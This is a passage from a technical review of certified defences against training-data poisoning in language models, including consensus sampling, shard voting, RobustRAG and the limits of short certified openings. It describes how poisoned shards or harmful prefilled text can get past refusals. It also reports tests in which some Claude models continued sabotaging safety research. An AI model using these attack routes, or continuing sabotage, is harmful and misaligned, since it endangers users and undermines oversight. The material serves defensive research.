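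Narang and colleagues provide better evidence on that question because they ran consensus sampling on their fine-tuned language models. They allowed 64 drafts per request in the first test below and 20 in the others.

| Task | Models | s | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, with models that had learned different opening words | 2 | 1 | 0 of 64 |
| Identifying what a user is asking for | 4 | 1 | 321 to 326 of 360 |
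| Medical questions, with one, two or three bad models | 4 | 1 | 4 of 240 in total |
| Medical questions, with one bad model | 4 | 3 | 78 of 80 |
| Medical questions, with five bad models | 6 | 1 | 89 of 320 |

The first test used the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models, each of which assigned extremely low probability to the other's drafts. The minimum rule could avoid both prefixes because it works token by token. A whole-response rule can only accept or reject complete drafts from the models, and here every draft was likely to begin with an unwanted prefix.

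The difference between the second and third rows supports Kalai and colleagues' expectation about constrained answers. To identify a request, the models filled in a short, fixed format, but when giving medical advice they could word the same point in many ways. The four medical answers came from more than 4,700 drafts.

Raising s to 3 almost eliminated abstention when three of the four models were good, and only one of the 78 answers was harmful. The three good models gave harmful advice in about 4% of their own answers, so with 20 rounds the theorem only limits the rate of harmful answers to 83%. A token-level quorum of three also gave one harmful answer on this test, and it answered all 80 requests. The good models shared the same training data and differed only in random seed, which probably made agreement easier than it would be between models trained on different shards.

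The six models in the last row are closer to shard models, because Narang and colleagues trained each on a separate set of examples. Consensus sampling answered 28% of the medical requests, and 2 of its 89 answers were harmful. The base-relative rule responded to all 320 requests and gave 5 harmful answers, so consensus sampling was no safer per answer.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The system keeps every rejected draft. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s drafts with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the m − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the draft with the highest total.

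The limit on harm then gains an extra term:

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)<sup>R</sup> · ρ(U).

Here Z is the chance that a round accepts a draft, which equals the overlap when s is 1. ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback returns a harmful response. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the term is negligible only if R is large compared with 1/Z, and then the system would rarely abstain anyway. In Narang and colleagues' medical tests with s = 1, the fallback would have had to supply 236 of the 240 answers.

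In the two-model example, the harmful draft has a 4% chance of acceptance and the safe draft has none, so the fallback selects the harmful draft whenever it has appeared. With ten rounds, the system returns a harmful response 99.9% of the time, compared with 18% for ordinary consensus sampling. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that fewer than half the models are unsafe. But the paper also presents the method as robust in practice when exactly half are unsafe.

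The reported "safe rate", the share of final responses that came from a safe model, increased fivefold in the experiments. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. The last column of the table is 100% minus the percentages of safe responses and abstentions.

| Unsafe models | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
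| | Reliable version | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% |
| | Reliable version | 81.49% | 0% | 18.51% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| | Reliable version | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

The reliable version thus returned many more responses from safe models, but it also returned 1.6 to 2.2 times as many from unsafe ones. That is worse for a defender who would rather have no answer than a harmful one. However, the experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering safe models' probabilities, and a response from an unsafe model is not necessarily harmful.

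### When most of the models are hostile

If at least half the models are hostile, they can block every safe response in consensus sampling. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover correct answers even then, by letting the models correct one another before a response is complete.

Suppose three of five models answer C and two answer B. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the attacker controls the three or the two. A rule that favours C is right in one case and wrong in the other. So no rule that uses only the final answers, and treats all models and all answers alike, can handle both a hostile minority and a slight hostile majority.

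Liu and colleagues therefore have the models take turns writing one shared response, at most 100 tokens per turn, so a clean model can correct a mistake before the others build on it. An earlier version of the paper described this as token-level collaboration. The system produces five such responses and takes a vote on their final answers.

Liu and colleagues tested this with five model families on six sets of mathematics and logic problems. With three or four of the five models corrupted, taking turns was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than voting on separate answers. With one or two corrupted, the two were about equally accurate. The most striking case was Llama-3.3-70B on problems that required keeping track of objects as people swapped them. With three corrupted models, accuracy rose from 0.8% with voting to 89.1% with taking turns.

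These models were not trained on separate shards or on poisoned data. In the main tests, a corrupted model was an ordinary one whose private prompt confidently recommended a wrong answer. Such a model can still follow a good argument. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each model's turns on 32 problems by scoring how strongly the shared text favoured the correct answer over the planted one. In complete cycles of five turns, a clean model's turn moved the score by an average of 0.352 towards the correct answer, while a corrupted model's turn moved it by only 0.047 towards the planted one. Two clean models could therefore outweigh three corrupted ones.

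A model with a trained backdoor might be harder to correct, and their theorem guarantees progress only if the clean turns help more than the corrupted turns hurt. Taking turns also lets each corrupted model write up to 100 tokens that no other model can block. That may be tolerable when only the final answer to a mathematics problem matters, but if the text itself is harmful, a later correction can't prevent the harm.

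## How guarantees for single tokens combine over a long response

A guarantee for one token may mean little for a response of several hundred, depending on how the system combines its models. If the models vote on each token without randomness, guarantees for the individual tokens in the opening of a response combine into an equally strong guarantee for the whole opening. If the system samples tokens at random, the attacker gets another chance to change the response at every token, so the guarantee weakens as the response grows.

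### Votes on a shared text

Suppose 20 shard models vote on each token, and all continue from the prompt plus the tokens that have won so far. The margins of the first four votes are 18, 16, 12 and 1. Since k poisoned examples can't overturn a margin of at least 2k + 1, the votes individually withstand 8, 7, 5 and 0 poisoned examples. The defender can certify the first three tokens together against up to 5 poisoned examples, the smallest of their three numbers, but can't certify the fourth against even one.

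This needs a proof, because an attacker who changes an early token changes the input to every later vote. Let D be the actual training data and D′ any dataset within k changes of it. Suppose each of the first L votes has a margin of at least 2k + 1.

1. At most k shards differ between D and D′. Every other shard produces exactly the same model from both datasets.
2. For the first token, every model receives the prompt and nothing else. The unchanged models vote as before, so at most k votes differ. That is too few to change the winner, so the first token is the same.
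3. Now suppose that the first i − 1 tokens are the same under both datasets. Every model then receives the same input for token i as before, so again at most k votes differ, and token i is the same.
4. Applying step 3 repeatedly carries the result from the first token to the L-th.

Poisoned examples act during training, so the same k models are corrupted at every step of the response. The margin rule already allows for the attacker controlling all k of their votes each time. If every margin in the first 100 tokens is at least 11, those tokens are therefore as safe against five poisoned examples as a single token with that margin.

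The minimum across tokens is also the strongest possible guarantee if one poisoned training example is enough to control the model trained on a shard. The controlled models can vote normally until they reach the token with the weakest guarantee, then switch their votes. In the example, a unanimous vote on the fifth token would not help the defender, because an attacker could already have changed the fourth token, which the models read before voting on the fifth.

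Ghitu and Wicker use this rule but barely prove it. They argue that an attacker whose budget equals the smallest radius can change the weakest token. This shows that an attack succeeds at that budget, but a certificate must show that every smaller attack fails. That follows trivially from their definition of the radius, because an opening changes only if one of its tokens does. However, a radius defined that way already allows for attacks on earlier tokens, and a defender can't compute it from a vote count. The induction shows that the rule also holds for radii that a defender can compute from vote counts.

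### Fixed randomness and separate drafts

The induction assumes that an unchanged model casts the same vote as before, but its vote may differ if models vote at random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, consider certificates meaningful only for deterministic predictions.

A system can still use randomness if it fixes the random numbers independently of the training data, with a separate number for each model at each position. Each vote then depends only on the shard, the text so far and that number. The certificate compares the actual run with a run on clean data that uses the same numbers. If the models instead took turns drawing from one common sequence, a corrupted model could change every later vote by drawing an extra number. Levine and Feizi avoid the same problem in training by using each shard's index as its random seed.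 The numbers don't have to be secret, because the proof covers every dataset within the budget, including one designed by an attacker who knows the numbers.

The induction also relies on all the models continuing from the same text. It would be simpler to have each model write a complete draft alone, then take the most common token at each position. At most k drafts can change, so a margin of 2k + 1 at any position certifies the token there, even if the votes at other positions are close.

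Choosing the most common word at each position across the models' drafts may produce text that no model would write. Suppose three models write "Never mix these", "Always separate these" and "Always mix carefully". The most common words give "Always mix these". Drafts also become misaligned easily, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it.

Ghitu and Wicker describe models voting on a shared text, but they say in their appendix that, for stability, each model wrote its answer to a prompt only once and they stored these answers for certification. If their results for longer stretches come from the stored answers, the certificates apply to text pieced together from those answers, not to the text the models would produce by voting on a shared text. The first-token results are the same either way, because each model's first vote depends only on the prompt.

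### Exact harmful phrases

The validity guarantee for a whole phrase can use the largest of its tokens' radii, because an attacker must win the vote on every token to produce the phrase. Suppose the harmful reply is "Mix bleach with ammonia", each word is a token, and the validity radii are 4, 7, 0 and 9. The radius for "with" is zero because the clean models would themselves write "with" after "Mix bleach". No attack with fewer than nine changes to the training data can produce the whole phrase. Ghitu and Wicker instead use the smallest radius, which is needlessly weak. In this example it is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

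The smallest radius instead shows whether an attacker can make the system continue a harmful phrase from at least one point, given that the text before that point is already in the context. This matters if a user can paste in the first half of a harmful answer. Ghitu and Wicker measured validity this way and describe the setting as overly conservative. If the system starts with an empty response, certifying any one token of the phrase is enough to block the whole phrase.

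The true number of changes can be higher than the largest radius, because the same captured shards have to win the vote at every position. For example, capturing a shard may help elect "Mix" but add nothing to the vote for "ammonia", because the shard already votes for that token. Finding the exact number requires searching for the smallest set of shards whose capture elects the target token at every position.

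However, this protection covers only that exact wording at the start of the response. If the system first writes "For a stronger cleaner," the models vote on "mix" after different text, so the calculated radii no longer apply.

### Drawing tokens at random

In a plain average of 20 models, one corrupted model can give a harmful token at least a 5% chance at every step. The chance that the token appears at least once in L tokens is at least

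1 − 0.95<sup>L</sup>,

which is about 51% after 14 tokens and 99% after 100. Keeping this chance down to 10% over 100 tokens would take about 950 models.

If the attacker needs five tokens in a row that clean models would never write, the chance of getting them from a given starting point is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three million. But if the clean models would continue naturally after the first token, as they might after "Sure", the attacker needs only that one, and the chance of getting it is 0.05.

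A limit on privacy loss weakens less as the response gets longer. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If one source of data can change each token's probability by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, it can change the probability of a response of L tokens by a factor of at most e<sup>Lε</sup>. At ε = 0.1, the limit on total privacy loss for a response of 100 tokens is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

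This simple sum assumes that every token the system draws reveals as much as possible, always in the same direction. In fact, some tokens make the source's presence look more likely and others less, so the losses partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem uses this to give a smaller total, in return for a small allowance for failure δ:

ε<sub>total</sub> = ε · √(2L · ln(1/δ)) + L · ε · (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1).

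For 100 tokens at 0.1 each and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a total of about 5.9, compared with a simple sum of 10. A total of 5.9 corresponds to a factor of about 350. The formula improves on the simple sum only for longer texts. For ten tokens, it gives 1.6, which is worse than the simple sum of 1.0.

More precise accounting lowers the total a little further. Flemings and colleagues cite a standard conversion that turns a loss of ε per token into ε²/2 on another scale, where losses add up. For 100 tokens this comes to 0.5, which the formula used by Amin and colleagues converts back to a total of about 5.3. Amin and colleagues' method of drawing from averaged scores loses only a quarter as much on that scale for the same ε, which lowers the total to about 2.5.

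These differences greatly affect the guarantee against poisoning. Suppose the combined models would produce a particular harmful text once in a million runs if all their training data were clean. If one source is poisoned, the simple sum limits the chance of that text to about 2%, and advanced composition limits it to about 0.04%.

### The minimum rule over many tokens

At a single step, the minimum rule gives a token at most the clean model's probability divided by the overlap Z. Multiplying over the whole response gives

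p(response) ≤ p<sub>clean</sub>(response) / (Z<sub>1</sub> · Z<sub>2</sub> · … · Z<sub>L</sub>).

With an overlap of 0.9 at every token, the factor after 100 tokens is 1/0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 38,000. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, the typical overlap for their larger models appeared to be about 0.8, which gives a factor of about five billion. At that factor, a harmful text that the clean model would write once in a trillion runs could appear as often as once in 200.

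The product depends on the text. Tokens on which the models agree completely have an overlap of one and leave the product unchanged, so a rigid format weakens the guarantee much less than free prose does. But an attacker can lower the overlap by making the corrupted model disagree, so measurements on ordinary text don't bound the factor during an attack.

If the models are compared on whole responses instead, a small overlap leads to abstention. The size of that overlap depends on the kind of disagreement, so it can differ between two pairs of models even if both pairs have an overlap of 0.9 at every token of a 100-token response.

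- Each model in the first pair gives 10% of its probability at every step to tokens that the other never uses. The models share only the texts that contain none of these tokens, so their overlap on whole responses is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003.
- The other pair always chooses between the same two words. One model gives them 50% each, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. Many complete texts are then about equally likely under both models, and the overlap is about 0.3.

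Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling with R rounds abstains with probability (1 − Z)<sup>R</sup>, where Z is this overlap when s = 1. With 20 rounds, the system would abstain on more than 99.9% of requests with the first pair and about one in 2,000 with the second. With either pair, it would return harmful text at most 20 times as often as the clean model does. The minimum rule applied to each token always answers, but its upper limit for both pairs is 38,000 times the clean model's rate.

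### Following every branch

A response may be acceptable even if an attacker can change some of its tokens. A defender can therefore work out every response an attacker could cause and judge whether the worst one is acceptable.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that look up passages and put them in the model's prompt. The attacker corrupts some of the passages instead of the training data, but the defence, RobustRAG, works much like a set of shard models. In the version called secure decoding, the model reads each passage in a separate prompt, and the system adds up the next-token probabilities. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than a threshold η, the system picks it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model predicts without any passages, which the attacker can't influence.

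Each added bad passage can change the lead by at most 1, so the lead among the clean passages alone determines what k′ bad passages can do.

| Lead among the clean passages | Tokens that the system might pick |
|---|---|
| More than η + k′ | The leading token |
| More than the difference between η and k′, up to η + k′ | The leading token or the no-passage token |
| Above zero, up to η − k′ | The no-passage token |
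| Anything else | Possibly any token, so certification fails |

With one bad passage and η = 4, the method always picks the leading token if its lead is above 5, and always picks the no-passage token if the lead is 3 or less. If the lead is above 3 but no more than 5, the attacker can choose either token, so the procedure follows both branches to the end. Certification fails only if two tokens tie exactly. With η = 0, certification fails whenever the lead is 1 or less, just as one close vote ends a certified opening.

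When every branch is complete, another language model scores the responses, and the lowest score is the guarantee. Ten open choices along each path can produce 1,024 responses. In some experiments, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 when there were more than about a thousand responses. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, because the sample may not include the worst response.

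The method was tested on 50 short biographies, scored from 0 to 100, using ten passages found by search. With η = 4, Mistral-7B averaged 63.4 without an attack and was guaranteed to average at least 51.2 if one passage was bad. An ordinary system that reads all the passages together scored 78.4 without an attack but has no guarantee. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 with no passages at all, and bad passages can't lower that score, so a user who cared only about the worst case would be better off without search. With Llama-2-7B, search improved the worst case, because the guarantee was 41.6 and the score without passages was only 19.6.

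The same scheme could work with shard models if the attacker has not poisoned the base model, which would supply the fallback token. Poisoning a shard replaces a clean prediction instead of adding a bad one, so it could change the lead by 2. The calculation also requires clean passages and a reference answer for scoring, so it measures performance on test questions and can't certify a live answer.

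*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) had earlier followed branches for poisoned training data in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn a reward. It split recordings of past play into parts, trained one program on each and had the programs vote on every action. The difficulty is the same as with text, because a changed move leads to a different position in the game, where the programs cast different votes.

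For each position, Wu and colleagues calculate every action that an attacker with budget K could make win. Their formula is the count that Ghitu and Wicker use for validity, with a correction for ties. The formula was already used against poisoned data in 2022, and it doesn't contain the suspected error. The search then follows these actions from every position it can reach, and the guarantee is the lowest total reward on any path.

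This search assumes that an action always leads to the same next position. Text meets this condition because the next input is the text so far plus the chosen token. The guarantee can be too pessimistic because the search lets the attacker control different programs at different moves, while a real attacker controls the same set throughout. For text, the larger problem is the number of branches. Once an attacker can change enough votes to make a token that had none win, nearly all of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary become possible at that step. The search is therefore practical only while the votes stay concentrated. RobustRAG avoids this growth in branches because its fallback usually leaves at most two options.

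Wu and colleagues also tried pooling the votes from the last few moves. This strengthened the guarantees in the video game Freeway, where a good move tends to stay good for a while. It usually didn't strengthen them in Breakout or a driving simulation. Pooling would probably not help with text, because the right token rarely stays the same from one position to the next.

### Voting on whole phrases

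Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write a phrase of several tokens on its own, then hold a vote on whole phrases. The margin rule still applies, with phrases in place of tokens. If the winning phrase is then added to a shared text, the induction also holds.

The paper describes the resulting guarantee as potentially looser than the one from voting on each token in one place, and as tighter in another. Either can be true, depending on how the models disagree. For a case where it is tighter, suppose 12 of 20 models write the same five-token phrase, and the other eight write eight different phrases that all begin with the same token, which differs from the first token of the majority's phrase. The vote on phrases is 12 to 1, which withstands five poisoned examples. If the models vote token by token, the first vote is 12 to 8, which withstands only one.

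Suppose that at each of the five positions, a different group of four models prefers another word and then returns to the majority's wording. If the models vote on each token, every vote is 16 to 4 and withstands five poisoned examples. But no model writes the majority's whole phrase when working alone, so a vote on whole phrases gives four votes to each of five phrases, and the defender can certify nothing.

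In tests with five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker certified about as many of the first two phrases as they had when voting on tokens, and noticeably more of the third, fourth and fifth. They must have certified each phrase separately, because the share of responses certified without a break from the start can't rise from one phrase to the next. Separate certification also fits their use of stored drafts.

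They attribute the rise to the drafts settling into refusals and stock phrases, such as an apology for being unable to help. The models agree on these, but that is little evidence that they would agree on more informative text.

### Certifying a batch of prompts

An attacker who wants to change many answers must change them all with the same set of poisoned shards. Suppose six shard models vote on two prompts, with ties going to A.

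| | Shards voting for A | Shards voting for B | Shards voting for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 |
| Second prompt | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Poisoning shard 1, 2 or 3 changes the first answer, and poisoning shard 4, 5 or 6 changes the second. The defender therefore can't certify either answer against one poisoned shard. But poisoning a single shard never changes both, so at least one answer stays the same.

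Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate for image classifiers. Their program searches for the largest number of predictions that a single poisoning can change and subtracts it from the number of test images. The search is very slow for large test sets, so they divide the images into batches and add up the maximum for each batch. This lowers the guarantee, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for each batch. With one image per batch, the result is the ordinary certificate for single predictions.

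Such a certificate bounds an average, so a figure of 73% means that at least 73 of 100 answers stay the same, but it doesn't identify which ones. This helps someone auditing a whole test set, but it doesn't assure a user that the one answer they are reading is unchanged. An attacker who cares about a single prompt can still aim all the poisoned data the certificate allows for at that prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker adapted the method to text, but their theorem misuses the result of their optimization problem. The problem finds the largest share of prompts that an attack can break, and the theorem guarantees that at least this share keeps its original predictions. Taken literally, this would certify no prompts when the attacker does nothing and all of them when the attacker controls every shard. The guarantee should be one minus the maximum, as in Chen and colleagues' version. The reported percentages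 fall as the attacker's budget grows, so the code probably does subtract. The table shows how the percentages change when prompts are certified in batches of 100 instead of separately, using plain votes of 20 models.

| Model | Guarantee for the first token | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 94.6% → 95.1% | 70.2% → 71.6% | 45.5% → 46.3% |
| | Validity | 100% → 100% | 99.1% → 100% | 54.8% → 99.0% |
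| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 86.3% → 88.4% | 45.2% → 54.4% | 9.6% → 9.4% |
| | Validity | 100% → 100% | 98.5% → 100% | 26.2% → 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 91.8% → 93.0% | 67.4% → 70.0% | 22.5% → 22.1% |
| | Validity | 100% → 100% | 95.6% → 100% | 38.6% → 92.6% |

The gains in stability are modest, and a run-off on single prompts achieves far larger ones. A correct batch certificate can never be lower than the separate ones for the same prompts, so the small drops at k = 9 may have occurred because batches of exactly 100 left out some test prompts.

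The stability program can also miss some broken prompts and so certify too many, because it only covers attacks that make the runner-up win, whereas Chen and colleagues check every alternative. Suppose A has 7 votes and B and C have 6 each, with B treated as the runner-up. Capturing two of B's shards can make C win 8 to 7, but the program counts those shards as useless to the attacker because they already vote for B.

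The large gains in validity can't be right. With Gemma2-2B, the single-prompt method failed to certify 34% of prompts at k = 7, and by its formula the leading token had at most 14 of the 20 votes on each of them. Suppose an attacker controls any nine shards and makes the models trained on them all vote for the target. The target wins unless at least nine of the other 11 models agree on another token. If the leading token started with 14 votes, that happens for only about 22% of the possible choices of nine shards. An attack on nine randomly chosen shards would therefore succeed, on average, on at least 78% of these prompts, or about 27% of all prompts. A valid guarantee at k = 9 could not be much above 73%, but the reported figure is 95.5%.

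The cause may be related to a misprint in the program. According to the proof, the attacker gains nothing more from shards that already vote for the target, so the program should exclude them. The printed condition excludes all the other shards instead. If the code did the same, a target with no votes would appear impossible to elect at any budget, and the percentages would be close to 100.

Ghitu and Wicker also report longer certified openings with batches. At k = 1, the average length rose by a little over one token for all three models (from 6.1 to 7.3 for OLMo-1B, for example). They certify the batch separately at each position and describe the result as a proxy for stability. The answers that survive at the third token may not be the ones that survived at the first, so this doesn't prove that any particular opening is stable.

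They use batches with conversations in mind. If a user responds to dangerous advice by asking "Are you sure?", an attacker has to corrupt the second answer as well as the first. But the prompt for the second answer contains the first answer. If the attacker changes the first answer, the models then vote on a prompt that was not in the batch, so the certificate does not cover it.

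## What a certified opening says about the rest of the response

A certified prefix guarantees that no attack within the budget can change the opening words of a response, but the guarantee doesn't cover the words that follow. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with 20 shards, these prefixes averaged fewer than nine tokens even when the attacker could change only one training example.

### How long the certified openings were

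Ghitu and Wicker report two averages. The stability horizon is the average length of the certified prefix, which is zero when the vote can't certify the first token of the response. They describe the validity horizon as the average length before an attacker can induce the unsafe reply from the preference data.

| Model | Average length in tokens | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
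| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| | Stability, run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| | Validity, plain vote | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| | Stability, run-off | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| | Validity, plain vote | 20.49 | 19.09 | 18.45 | 13.12 | 8.19 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 6.30 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
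| | Stability, run-off | 7.96 | 7.67 | 4.52 | 2.68 | 1.30 |
| | Validity, plain vote | 25.43 | 23.87 | 21.84 | 14.72 | 8.56 |

With plain votes and k = 1, the certified prefix averaged about six tokens. At k = 9 it averaged half a token or less, because most prompts had no certified tokens. For Gemma2-2B, fewer than 10% of prompts had a certified first token, and the prefixes on those prompts averaged 2.6 tokens. Run-offs more than doubled the average at k = 3, 5 and 7 for all three models, but the average at k = 5 was still only three to five tokens.

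Ghitu and Wicker state no length limit for these tests, but the stability figures suggest there was one. With run-offs, all three averages at k = 1 are close to 8, and Qwen1.5-4B's falls only from 7.96 to 7.67 when the budget triples. A limit of about ten tokens would produce this pattern, because every prefix that reached the limit would be recorded as the same length. Their appendix also compares its results with the main tests for "the first 10 tokens". If there was a limit, the true averages at small budgets are higher than the table shows. The averages at large budgets would hardly change, since few prefixes reach the limit.

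The validity horizons look much better, but they probably don't measure an unbroken stretch of certified tokens. No certificate is possible at a position where the vote already picks the unsafe reply's next token. If this happened at 30% of positions, which would not be unusual for ordinary text, fewer than one reply in a thousand would go 20 tokens without this happening, and the average run would last between two and three tokens.

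The Gemma2-2B results at k = 9 are also hard to explain if the certified tokens form an unbroken stretch from the start of each response. Only 26% of prompts had a certified first token, so the stretches on those prompts would have to average 31 tokens to give the overall average of 8.19. At k = 1, the average over all prompts was only 20.

The printed definition may explain this, because it sets the horizon at the last position where the reply's token fails to win, even if the reply's tokens win at earlier positions. The suspected mistake in the vote count would also inflate the horizon. If Ghitu and Wicker calculated the horizon as printed, a longer one is not always better. Blocking only the first token gives a horizon of 1 and stops the whole reply, while blocking only the twentieth gives a horizon of 20 and lets 19 tokens through.

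The validity horizons reported for prompts certified in batches are at least 21 tokens at k = 9, but the same batch method gave first-token validity figures that can't be right.

Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is much more secure than direct preference optimisation. But they compare 500 models choosing among 150 tools with 20 models writing open-ended replies, so the difference could come from the task or the number of shards.

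### How harm can follow a certified opening

An attacker can leave the certified words alone and change the response at the first close vote. Ghitu and Wicker's safe cleaning tip begins "You should clean the surface using", which is about six tokens. The next words are "a combination of bleach and water", and an attacker who controls them can replace "water" with "ammonia". In their laboratory example, they estimate that "2.3g" takes four tokens. Six certified tokens would then cover "Add 2.3g of" but leave the name of the compound and the temperature open to tampering.

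The attacker may not have to win many votes. All the models continue from the same text, so once the poisoned models have won a few close votes, the clean models also continue from the attacker's words. If the text already contains "Mix the bleach with", some clean models might vote for "ammonia" next.

Certified text can also be harmful without any poisoning, because stability means only that poisoning did not change the text. Suppose all 20 shard models start from a pretrained model that learned from the web that butter soothes burns. They may all recommend butter, and a vote of 20 to 0 certifies this bad advice against nine poisoned examples. Similarly, if a prompt gets around safety training and the clean models would comply with it, the vote can certify "Sure" as firmly as it would have certified "Sorry". Ghitu and Wicker list prompt-based attacks among the threats their guarantees do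 not cover.

A validity certificate covers only the listed wording from a given starting point. It does not cover a paraphrase such as "add some ammonia to the bleach", or the listed phrase after a different opening. It may not even cover the same text spelled with different tokens, because it applies to one particular token sequence and a model can often spell a word with either one token or several shorter ones.

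### How far safety training reaches into a response

If an attacker gets a few harmful words into a response, the outcome depends on whether the clean models continue them or return to a safe answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training affected mainly the first few tokens. On harmful answers, the predictions of the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed greatly from those of the base models at the start of an answer and much less after that.

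On 330 harmful requests, the trained Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often the resulting responses were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
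| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Safety training can therefore succeed in ordinary tests by teaching the model little more than an opening phrase. Researchers test what happens without that phrase by starting the reply with harmful text and checking whether the model continues it. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful answers from the trained models rose from almost zero to more than half as the supplied text got longer.

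Newer models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of harmful text reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have missed a model that switched to harmless advice without refusing.

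*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the effects of safety training stay near the start of a response. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the effect is 50 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, which leaves training little to correct there. The proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of the later tokens. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, which supports a weaker version of the effect.

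They also tested the case closest to a certified refusal, where a response begins safely and harmful words appear later. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of additional training, then placed harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens either at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful results, and each range runs from the shortest passage to the longest.

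| Additional training | Passage at the start | Passage within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful passage at any point | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

With ordinary training, a safe opening made almost no difference to what followed the harmful passage. Qi and colleagues' method of training on bad openings helped less when the passage came later. Lyu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, picks the most damaging of 32 random positions for each training example and teaches the model to return to its refusal from there.

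A certified refusal is thus weak protection once the attacker has inserted a harmful passage. But inserting one by vote is harder than placing it there in a test. The poisoned models would have to win several votes in a row, at least at first, while the clean models were still voting to continue the refusal. They are more likely to succeed where the clean models disagree, such as at the end of a sentence, where one model may stop, another may repeat the apology and a third may suggest something else.

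Other recent training methods are meant to extend safety further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Its method raised the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, safety training with this method made a typical unsafe token in that range about 8,000 times less likely, rather than about 27 times.

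Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four such models. The reasoning was rarely harmful, but when it was, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar trained a small model to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning and still give a safe answer, by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead collects a model's own failures during training and teaches it to recover from those exact points.

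A short certified prefix is even less useful for reasoning models. If the shard models also vote on the reasoning, the certified prefix will usually end long before the answer begins.

Some recent commercial models do change course after a bad start. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed four Claude models in tasks where earlier actions had already begun to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. These figures aren't comparable with the refusal rates above, because sabotage is a different kind of harm from dangerous text in a reply. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but slightly worse at resisting replies that start with harmful text.

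A defender could train the shared starting model to recover before fine-tuning it on the shards. An attacker who poisons only the shard data could then undo that training only in the poisoned shard models. The clean models would keep it unless ordinary fine-tuning erased it.

### Why refusals are easier to certify

Shallow safety training is also a reason to certify openings. Qi and colleagues found that their base models gave harmful answers to most requests, but that starting the response with a six-token refusal reduced the rate to 1% or 2%. They also found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful examples changed its first few tokens the most. Poisoned data that undoes safety training is therefore likely to mainly affect the tokens that a short certificate can cover.

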